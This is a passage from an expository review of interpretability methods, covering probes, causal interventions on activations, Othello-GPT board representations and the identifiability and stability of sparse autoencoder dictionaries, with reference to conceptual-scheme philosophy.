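Under reading (c), a control task keeps the content fixed and replaces the scheme with an arbitrary one. This comes close to measuring what the labels and the fitting contribute by themselves, but only if the arbitrary scheme is a fair comparison. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas a control task always gives it the same label. The control therefore rewards memorising and does not closely resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored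 74.48% on random labels, although other comparisons had suggested that it learned little by itself. Activations carry each word's identity, which determines its random label, so success on the control comes partly from the activations.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease differently, by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), real and random labels at one layer gave similar accuracies of 97.5% and 91.9%, but the real labels took 85 kilobits and the random labels took 470.

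It matters whether a linear probe can extract information, because each layer begins with weighted sums and so the next layer can extract the same information in one step. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether linear probes could distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 67 datasets. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest of 25 models and on 94.0% for the best one. A failure shows only that a linear probe cannot find the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure that comparable linear probes had partly missed.

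Even a large set of successful probes may leave much of an activation unexplained. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) studied models doing arithmetic and decoded 1,445 of 1,620 candidate combinations, or 89%. The directions for different concepts overlapped heavily, partly because the concepts were functions of the same digits. For addition, the activations also had structure outside the probes' directions that no label on the list accounted for, and its largest component averaged 6 to 8 times the noise level.

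### One label and several directions

A researcher chooses a probe's examples as well as its labels, and the examples can change what the probe measures without changing its accuracy.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) begins by comparing two hypothetical probes meant to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. The first gives a review 1 point for praising the service and nothing for anything else. The second also adds half a point for praising the food. Reviews that praise the service therefore get 1 or 1.5 points from the second probe, and all others get 0 or 0.5. It still ranks every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, but its score changes when only the praise for the food changes.

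Klein then looked for such probes in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. He selected training reviews so that opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time, and he tested the probes on pairs of reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. In Qwen, this edit moved the "service" scores of probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. In Gemma, the range was 25% to 63%. When food and service were uncorrelated in the training reviews, the scores of the most accurate Qwen probes moved by only 2% to 28% of the gap.

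A further comparison shows that the mixture comes from the sample used to train the probes. In ordinary product reviews, words like "not" and "never" go with negative opinions, while "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative ones. When Klein made each of these words correlate equally strongly with negative opinions in the training data, the probes picked up the first-person words at least as much as the negations, even though the model would not have met that link between first-person words and negative opinions in natural text.

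Two researchers could therefore use the same label on the same model and obtain probes for somewhat different categories, and the accuracy figures would not reveal the difference. Klein recommends preferring probes that do well on cases where the two properties differ, such as good service with bad food. This reduced the problem wherever it was serious and lowered accuracy only slightly. But the researcher has to think of food first, so the remedy depends on a second category chosen in advance. Klein says that sensitivity to properties nobody examined remains unknown. He tested linear probes on two fairly small models and used language models to judge whether the edits were clean.

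### What the network uses

To test whether a network uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activation and watch the output. The simplest change is to erase the direction. If the direction w has length 1, as (0.6, 0, 0.8) does, she measures how far the activation lies along w and subtracts that multiple of w. The activation (3, 1, 2) lies 3.4 along w, so she subtracts (2.04, 0, 2.72) and gets (0.96, 1, −0.72), which has no component along w. She puts this back into the network and runs the remaining layers. If the network relied on the direction to produce "is" or "are" correctly, it should now make more mistakes. She can also shift the activation to the singular side instead of erasing the direction.

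A single direction may not hold all the information about a property, so Elazar and colleagues (2021) fitted a probe, erased its direction, fitted another to what was left, and repeated the process. For comparison, they removed the same number of directions at random, since any large enough damage will make a network worse. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* reports their conclusion that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the property matters to the network's task.

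Recent experiments support the distinction between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe only on trials in which a model had given the wrong answer. In one condition, the probe recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance. *RepProbe* (2026) had a video model count repeated actions and trained a probe on the final activation from which the model produces its answer. The probe was far more accurate than the model, whose answers clustered on a few numbers regardless of the true count. Both the probe and the model's output step are linear, so the probe was more accurate because its weights had been fitted to the counts, not because it was more powerful.

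Erasure can also reveal differences between concepts that probes detect about equally well. In *What, Where, and How* (2026), probes for 24 programming-language constructs were at least 97.6% accurate at every layer of a code model. Removing the parts of the network specific to a construct had a clear effect for four of them, including "import" and "while". The removal failed the test for "break" and had no measurable effect for constructs with few such parts. The lack of effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use those constructs, because the removal may have been too small to matter.

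In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to analyse a probe that separates true from false statements. They listed the SAE features that contribute most to the probe and those to which the model's "True" or "False" answer is most sensitive. The two lists overlapped by about 12%, which is far more than chance but a small part of either list. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The study tested only one probe on one model, and the SAE reproduced the activations imperfectly.

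Changing a direction can also mislead, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* In a simplified case, activations have two entries. The first differs between singular and plural sentences, but no later layer uses it. The second can change the verb but is zero for both kinds of sentence. A plural sentence has the activation (1, 0) and a singular one (−1, 0). If an experimenter gives the singular activation the plural one's position along the diagonal direction (1, 1), it becomes (0, 1). The second entry is now 1 and the verb changes, so the diagonal looks like the direction the network uses for number, when the experimenter has actually switched on a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found real cases in the language model GPT-2 Small.

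How much a network must use information to count as representing something is partly a philosophical question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a network represents a property relative to a task if it uses information about the property to perform that task. The paper objects that a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city. By this standard, finding that information affects one choice between "is" and "are" goes only a small way towards showing that the network represents it.

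### Othello-GPT and two descriptions of a board

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of the game with legal moves. Its input was only lists of squares, such as "E3", without the rules, the board or the colours. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It did almost as well when trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so it had not simply memorised games.

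Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they achieved on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network but no lower than 25.4% on the untrained one, so their accuracy depended on what the network had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

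Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They marked each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes were now almost perfectly accurate, compared with 61.8% for guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game.

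| Probe and labels | Best accuracy, Li and colleagues | Best accuracy, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear; black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6% |

The labels made such a difference because a linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour from separate directions for whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when mt = 1. Suppose the network has one direction for m and another for t. A linear probe then computes a score am + ct + b, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Black discs require a + c + b > 0 and −a − c + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. White discs require a − c + b < 0 and −a + c + b < 0, and adding these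 gives b < 0. No value of b satisfies both. A nonlinear probe succeeds because it can in effect multiply m by t.

### Discovery or a choice between labels

In the second experiment, people proposed the categories "mine" and "yours", and the probe measured which of two human lists was easier to read from the activations. The result does not show that the experiment discovered the network's own categories. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) uses the same labels and defends them as "more natural" because a legal move in Othello depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. That argument can be made without looking inside any network. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn against "projecting our preconceptions".

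Interventions show that the network uses its representation of the board, but they cannot settle whether it represents discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Li and colleagues altered activations until their black-and-white probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the alteration. Nanda and colleagues did the same by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" and got 0.10 errors against 2.72. Both methods worked because, on any given turn, changing a disc's colour is the same as switching it between "mine" and "yours".

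Better evidence comes from attention heads, to which no probe had been fitted. These components move information between tokens, and Nanda and colleagues found some that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. Such a head switches between odd and even moves each turn, whereas a head that tracked Black would attend to Black's moves throughout the game. This pattern did not result from anyone's choice of labels, and it favours "mine" and "yours" as a description of how the network works.

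The experiment did show that one list of categories fitted the activations better than the other, and the result could have gone the other way. Researchers can use a probe to reject a proposed set of categories, or at least to show that it is awkward, but they have to propose a better one themselves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and found that the models learned very similar features for the board. This makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of one network, though whether an internal board amounts to a model of a world is a separate question.

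Davidson would not have counted the two lists as different conceptual schemes, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description of the board into the other without loss. "Black", for example, translates as "mine if Black is to move, and otherwise yours". The linear probe detects which of these two equivalent descriptions a network encodes as directions in its activations. This difference in format matters for explaining or changing the network's behaviour, but it does not show that the network has concepts which a speaker of "black" and "white" lacks.

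The preference for linear descriptions is also a human choice, though a well-motivated one. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could equally describe the same activations as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

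The network represents more than whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". Nanda and colleagues also trained a probe for discs that had just been flipped. The probe did well, and subtracting its direction changed the predicted moves in the expected way. They also found that, in the second half of the game, the network often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board correctly. They suggest that it may use shortcuts late in the game, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs. Testing that with a probe would require another set of labels.

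## Feature decomposition and the choice of a dictionary

A probe can recover only categories that someone has already listed. Feature decomposition, the approach behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), first finds a dictionary of directions, which researchers name afterwards. Reading (b), which treats the dictionary as scheme and the code as content, is plausible only if the activations support one dictionary over the alternatives.

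### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Feature decomposition usually starts from the model f(x) = Az(x), where f(x) is the activation for an input x, A is the dictionary, a matrix with one direction in each column, and z(x) is the code. The product Az(x) is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code.

A dictionary can hold more directions than the activation has entries because features can share dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Suppose a positive number stands for one feature and a negative number for the other. If the two rarely occur together, we can recover both almost perfectly with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. We apply it to the number to get the first feature, and to the number with its sign reversed to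 get the second. A linear readout leaves at least half the variation in each feature unexplained. A short vector can therefore carry many features if few of them are present at a time.

In a real network, nobody knows A or z, and an SAE estimates both. Its encoder computes weighted sums of the activation's entries, adds a bias to each, and applies a function such as ReLU to get the code. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make the following quantity small on average:

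‖f(x) − Âẑ(x)‖² + λS(ẑ(x))

The hats mark estimates. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S measures how much of the code is in use, and λ is the weight the researcher gives it. If S counts the non-zero entries and λ is 0.1, dropping a direction lowers the total when it adds 0.05 to the squared distance, but raises the total when it adds 0.2.

In the ReLU SAE, S is the sum of the code's entries, which is easier to optimise than a count. The TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries for each activation. In every design, the researcher chooses how many directions the dictionary has and, through λ or k, roughly how many can be active at once.

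### Two dictionaries for ten scenes

The activations Az do not determine the dictionary A and the code z. For any invertible matrix R, the dictionary AR⁻¹ and the code Rz give the same activations, because (AR⁻¹)(Rz) = Az.

Some choices of R are harmless, such as one that only reorders the directions. Another might double the length of a direction and halve its entries in the code. This would let a ReLU SAE lower its penalty without changing anything else, so designers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. But most choices of R mix the directions with one another, which changes the categories too.

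A view from a window shows how, adapting an example from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose a network represents a tree as (1, 0), a sidewalk as (0, 1), and the two together as (1, 1). Dictionary 1 contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), which we can name "tree" and "sidewalk". Dictionary 2 contains (1, 1) and (0, 1), or "tree with sidewalk" and "sidewalk". (To keep the numbers simple, the directions here do not all have length 1.)

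| Scene | Activation | Code in dictionary 1 | Code in dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Sidewalk alone | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Suppose that eight of ten scenes show both objects, one shows only a tree and one shows only a sidewalk. Dictionary 1 needs 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 non-zero entries to describe them, and dictionary 2 needs 8 + 2 + 1 = 11. If instead one scene shows both objects, eight show only a tree and one shows only a sidewalk, dictionary 1 needs 2 + 8 + 1 = 11 and dictionary 2 needs 1 + 16 + 1 = 18. The network represents trees and sidewalks in the same way in both cases, but which dictionary is sparser depends on how often the objects appear together.

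Banning negative entries removes the ambiguity. Dictionary 2 can describe a lone tree only as "tree with sidewalk" minus "sidewalk", so under the ban it has no code for that scene, and dictionary 1 is preferable regardless of the frequencies. ReLU and TopK SAEs impose this ban, which assumes that a feature can be absent or present to some degree but never present in a negative amount. That seems right for trees but is less obvious for the sentiment of a review, which might run from negative to positive along one direction.

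R is also a translation manual between the two dictionaries, since it turns every code in one into the matching code in the other. By Davidson's test, people using the two dictionaries would share a scheme, much like Putnam's two logicians, who count different numbers of objects. The dictionaries' users would disagree only over which categories are basic.

The ten scenes show how much depends on assumptions, but they are simpler than the usual SAE case because each dictionary has only two directions in two dimensions. If we add (1, 1) to dictionary 1 as a third direction, a scene with both objects has two codes in the same dictionary, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every scene now needs only one non-zero entry, which the ban on negative entries allows. Selecting a single dictionary requires stronger conditions when dictionaries have more directions than dimensions.

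### When an efficient dictionary is unique

Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for dictionaries of this kind. They assume there is a dictionary of M unit-length directions in which every input has an exact code with at most K non-zero entries, none negative. They call its features atomic. The theorem needs two further conditions.

One condition is that any combination of up to 2K directions must have a length at least γ times the length of the vector of coefficients, for some fixed positive γ. This guarantees that the code can be recovered from the activation. If two different codes with K nonzero entries gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K directions with length zero, which the condition forbids.

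The other condition, which Peng and colleagues call richness, requires every set of K features to occur in the inputs, at strengths varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. When K is 2, the pairs of strengths for any two features must not all fall on a finite number of lines.

The theorem covers any rival dictionary that describes every activation exactly and whose directions meet the same kind of condition. A rival with the same size and maximum code length as the atomic dictionary is the atomic dictionary with its directions in a different order. No rival can have a shorter maximum code length, and a rival with fewer directions must use at least 2K entries on some input. The theorem doesn't exclude a larger dictionary whose codes are no shorter.

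The reasoning is easiest to follow for two dictionaries of equal size with K = 2. In the first, activations for inputs with a tree and a sidewalk fill out one plane, and those for inputs with a tree and a car fill out another. The second, rival dictionary also uses two entries per input, so it can describe only points on the planes spanned by pairs of its own entries. Because of richness, it cannot cover the tree-and-sidewalk plane by combining different planes, since each would meet it in a line at most. So two of the rival's directions must span the tree-and-sidewalk plane, and two must span the tree-and-car plane. These planes meet only along the "tree" direction, so the direction shared by the rival's two pairs must be the "tree" direction.

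This also explains why the extra direction (1, 1) was so useful in the ten scenes. Trees and sidewalks always appeared at strength 1, so every scene with both fell on the same line, and one direction could cover them all. If the scenes had included activations such as (1, 0.3) and (0.6, 1), no single direction could have replaced the separate tree and sidewalk directions.

Peng and colleagues compare the problem to building a vocabulary that describes every situation in a few words. This is close to the traditional picture of scheme and content, with the words as scheme and the situations as content. But the theorem does not describe the situations independently of the vocabulary, because richness is defined by which combinations of atomic features occur. The argument isn't circular, since it establishes that if some dictionary stands in the right relation to the inputs, no other dictionary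 is equally efficient. Still, a researcher who doesn't yet have the dictionary cannot check whether the inputs are rich.

The theorem also does not prove that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis, because the features SAEs find vary so much in practice.

### Dictionaries that are too small

A real SAE has room for only some of the features and reconstructs activations imperfectly. Peng and colleagues prove that, in this case, an SAE recovers more of the atomic features as it grows, starting with the most common. They call this the recovery principle.

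A feature's prevalence is the share of inputs in which it is present. For a dictionary of m directions, let T(m) be the total prevalence of all features except the m most common. The theorem guarantees recovery of any feature whose prevalence is at least C × T(m), where the constant C does not depend on m. For example, if T(1,000) is 0.001, an SAE with 1,000 directions will recover every feature that is present in at least C × 0.1% of inputs. A feature is recovered if some direction in the SAE points almost the same way as the feature's atomic direction and is active on almost the same inputs.

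The guarantee holds only under several conditions. Each input must contain exactly K features, and the SAE must use codes of that length. The SAE's error must be within a constant factor of the lowest error possible for its size. The strengths of the features must be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. When one feature is present, any other must have some minimum chance of being absent, because two features that always occurred together could not be told apart from the data.

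The guarantee is also weak. If prevalence falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary size m, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover about twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of features than the guarantee covers, and they tolerated some error in choosing K.

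Many ordinary categories break the last condition because one includes another. Every text about a dog is also about a pet, so the feature "dog" never occurs without "pet". Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent feature and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. For sufficiently common families, this theorem guarantees which texts activate each entry, but it doesn't guarantee the entries' directions. Suppose p is the direction for "pet", d is the direction for "dog", and a text has "pet" at strength 1 and "dog" at strength 0.5. Its activation is p + 0.5d, which is also 1.5p + 0.5(d − p), so the second direction could be d or, after adjusting its length, d − p. Either way, one entry is active on every text about pets and another only on texts about dogs.

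How much this matters depends on what a category is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. They point out that researchers already work this way when they name an SAE entry by reading the texts that activate it. On this definition, two dictionaries with the same firing patterns contain the same concepts, even if their directions differ. But the definition would also treat Quine's examples "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" as one concept if they apply to exactly the same animals, even though they differ in meaning. If a network had a separate feature for each, the two would always be active together, and no decomposition based on activations could distinguish them.

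### Categories that an encoder can and cannot find

An SAE's encoder also limits which categories its entries can represent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits from the region of activation space where each entry can be active.

In a ReLU SAE, an entry is active when a weighted sum of the activation plus a bias is above zero. Suppose a network represents cold weather as (−1, 1), mild weather as (0, 1) and hot weather as (1, 1). Mild is halfway between cold and hot, so its sum, including the bias, is the average of theirs. If an entry is active for mild weather, that average is positive, so the entry must also be active for cold weather, hot weather or both, which means no single entry can represent "mild".

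In a TopK SAE, only the k highest-scoring entries stay active. In an example with k = 1, three directions of length 1 point at cold, mild and hot. The activation for mild weather lies 0.71 along the cold direction, 1 along mild and 0.71 along hot, so only the "mild" entry stays active. The activation for hot weather lies 0, 1 and 1.41 along the same directions, so only "hot" stays active. The TopK design can therefore give mild weather its own entry, which the ReLU design could not.

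Hindupur and colleagues show that the ReLU design and its variant JumpReLU assume a flat boundary between each concept and the others. TopK assumes instead that concepts differ in angle and, because k is the same for every input, that they all take up the same number of dimensions. Research on language models suggests otherwise, since the truth of a statement may need only one dimension, while the days of the week lie on a circle and need two.

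Hindupur and colleagues tested this analysis by training SAEs on synthetic data and real activations. They report that the SAEs missed concepts that broke the assumptions of their design. Their own SAE, SpaDE, allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it found concepts that the other designs had missed. They conclude that no design will be best for every network.

Combining entries can overcome some of these limits. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of ReLU entries can identify a concept as long as no other input lies inside the region that the concept's examples enclose. For example, if one entry is active for mild and hot weather and another for mild and cold weather, both are active only when the weather is mild. The proof shows that suitable encoder weights exist, but training may not find them. Still, the result means that an inventory of an SAE's categories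 depends on whether the researcher counts single entries or combinations.

An SAE's design therefore restricts what can count as a category, much as the choice of a linear probe does. A researcher using a probe knows which categories she is testing, but she may not notice that a concept is missing from an SAE's dictionary because the SAE cannot represent it.

### Concepts that form curves

Peng and colleagues build activations from separate directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues question whether directions are the right unit. They ran the language model Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one continuous property, such as a temperature, a colour, a year or a day of the week. The activations at layer 19 formed curves and curved surfaces on which similar values were close together. The model seems to use these shapes,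 because when the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

An SAE can represent such a curve with a small, fixed group of entries whose strengths vary along it, or it can tile the curve, with different entries active on different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama's activations and found that rebuilding each curve or surface took well over as many entries as the number of dimensions the shape spanned. The SAEs had mostly divided each shape among many overlapping local detectors. On the curve for calendar years, some entries followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others followed the decade. This is a reasonable way to sort years, but any one of those entries would give little indication that the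 activations form a continuous curve.

Tiling may explain why two training runs produce different dictionaries. Suppose that activations lie on a circle and an SAE has three directions for it, 120 degrees apart. It can reconstruct any point on the circle from at most two of them. The same three directions rotated by 60 degrees would work equally well. Each direction in one set is then 60 degrees from the nearest in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5 (vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0). Researchers often count two directions as matching only if their similarity is at least 0.7, so they would conclude that the dictionaries had nothing in common, even though both can reconstruct the same circle.

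Bhalla and colleagues found that the similarity of directions was a poor guide to which entries belonged to the same shape. Patterns of joint activity, including which entries were never active together, were a better guide. Using these patterns without labels, they recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one that tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard such regrouping as a workaround, because many entries respond to a mixture of things.

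Peng and colleagues reply that the sum of atomic features can trace a curve if those features tend to be active together in certain proportions. In their experiments, small sets of SAE features reproduced the curves for dates and colours. The same activations may therefore fit both accounts. Training the SAE several times could help to choose between them. If a curve is made of atomic features, each run should find much the same small set, whereas features that tile the curve arbitrarily should differ between runs.

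### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary could either add to a smaller one's categories or replace them. Bricken and colleagues (2023) observed replacement, now called feature splitting. One SAE had a single feature for text in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three features for it: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text.

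Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be broken into smaller parts). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of the small language model GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions, and also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

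A method called stitching tests for completeness by copying entries one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the entry has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the entry duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. Both kinds of entry were common. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. On text that activated this entry, error was higher than on other text by 0.29 for the larger SAE and 0.59 for the smaller one.

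To test whether an SAE's directions are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE to reconstruct the 49,152 directions in an existing SAE's dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to reconstruct each original one. It decomposed the direction for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model that saw only such a list of parts picked the right direction from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

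These results are strong evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions it reconstructed. The missing 45% may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. A conceptual scheme can in any case contain categories that have parts, such as "blue square", which we can analyse into "blue" and "square".

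Leask and colleagues use that example to explain why large dictionaries contain compounds. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six entries and use two of them for each object. An SAE with room for nine entries can learn one for each combination and use only one per object. Training rewards using fewer entries per object, so it favours the compounds. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires rich inputs, so it does not apply to this example, where no object is both red and blue and the colours and shapes do not vary in strength.

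Peng and colleagues predict that splitting is a temporary stage. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on two models and tested them on English words grouped by their first letters. For three of these sizes, the table shows the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the direction closest to "begins with a".

| Directions in the SAE | Words in ah- | Words in ab- | Words in ap- | Words in as- |
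|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle SAE had separate entries for ab-, ap- and as-, and its general entry mostly failed on words that start with them. The largest SAE had entries for the two-letter beginnings and a general entry that worked.

The explanation depends on how many entries an SAE has for a family of features. Suppose the family consists of "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the SAE has one entry for them, the best choice is a direction close to "pet", which is active for the whole family. If it has two, "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" work better because each text then needs only one active entry, but no entry is active for all pets. If it has three, it can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules.

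SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 directions were on average the best at detecting both broad and narrow categories across three sets of labels: the beginnings of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. The largest SAE for one of the models contained 114,762 pairs in which one feature appeared to include another, as "food" includes "potatoes" and "potatoes" includes "hash browns". But no SAE could reliably identify a city's continent until the researchers put the city's name into a question such as "what continent is Paris in".

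The general "a" entry no longer disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active entries as the largest, so splitting may come mainly from having too few active entries. This could explain much of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs all averaged between 35 and 44 active entries while the dictionary grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. Retraining the large GPT-2 SAEs with more active entries would directly test whether "Einstein" still breaks into parts.

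If this explanation is right, a researcher needs roughly the right code length to find the atomic dictionary, but the right length depends on that dictionary. Peng and colleagues also used the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms when they analysed the smaller ones. A still larger SAE might show that some of those features were molecules too.

### Whether retrained dictionaries agree

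If a network has one natural dictionary and SAEs can find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. They paired each entry of one SAE with an entry of the other to maximise the average similarity, first using the encoder vectors that detect each feature and then using the dictionary directions. An entry counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

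Two SAEs with 131,072 entries, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 entries, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

One unshared entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted fairly well which texts would activate it, so the unshared entries were not all noise. On average, though, entries that appeared in more of the SAEs were easier to describe. The SAEs agreed less when their dictionaries were larger or more entries were active at once, and more when they were trained for longer. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs.

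Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should look for "useful ways of cutting up the activation space into categories" rather than a universal list. They trace the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). This problem is different from the ambiguity of AR⁻¹ and Rz, because two training runs could produce different, worse dictionaries even if a single dictionary were best.

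Peng and colleagues report much higher agreement in some comparisons. They counted two features as matching if their dictionary directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 directions had a match in all five larger SAEs. They also trained SAEs on five mixtures of texts, and any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

For comparison, they applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the same mixtures. PCA finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Two mixtures shared at most 15% of these directions, and usually about 1%. This is good evidence that the overlap between SAEs does not come merely from similar data. It does not show what an SAE would find in an untrained network, which needs a separate control. Eight of the ten pairs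 of mixtures also had texts in common.

| Study and model | What differed between the SAEs | Directions in the SAE | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Random seed | 131,072 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Random seed | 32,768 | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini | Random seed | 32,768 | 55% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini | Random seed | 4,096 | 87% |
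| Peng and colleagues, Gemini and Nemotron | Size (matched in all larger SAEs) | 4,096 | 73% and 69% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini and Nemotron | Training texts | 16,384 | 26–59% |

The figures of 30% and 70% are compatible because they are shares of different things. In the Gemini model, 2,974 features persisted from the SAE with 4,096 directions. That is 73% of the small dictionary but would be only about 2% of one with 131,072 directions. A large SAE could contain nearly all the stable features of a small one and still differ in most of its other entries from a second SAE trained the same way. Both studies give this some support. Peng and colleagues found that more common features were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the most frequently active entries tended to be shared by all nine runs and the rarest by none, though a significant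 number of unshared entries were also quite active.

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter criterion, requiring the encoder vectors to match as well as the directions, and this alone should make their figures lower. Peng and colleagues also compared which texts activated each feature. By this measure, 60% of the 4,096 features persisted in one model and 66% in the other.

The studies also used different kinds of network. Paulo and Belrose studied activations inside models that predict text. Peng and colleagues studied two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. A search engine can use such vectors to find passages with similar meanings. These vectors may be easier to split into stable topics than the activations a model uses while choosing its next word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models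 next.

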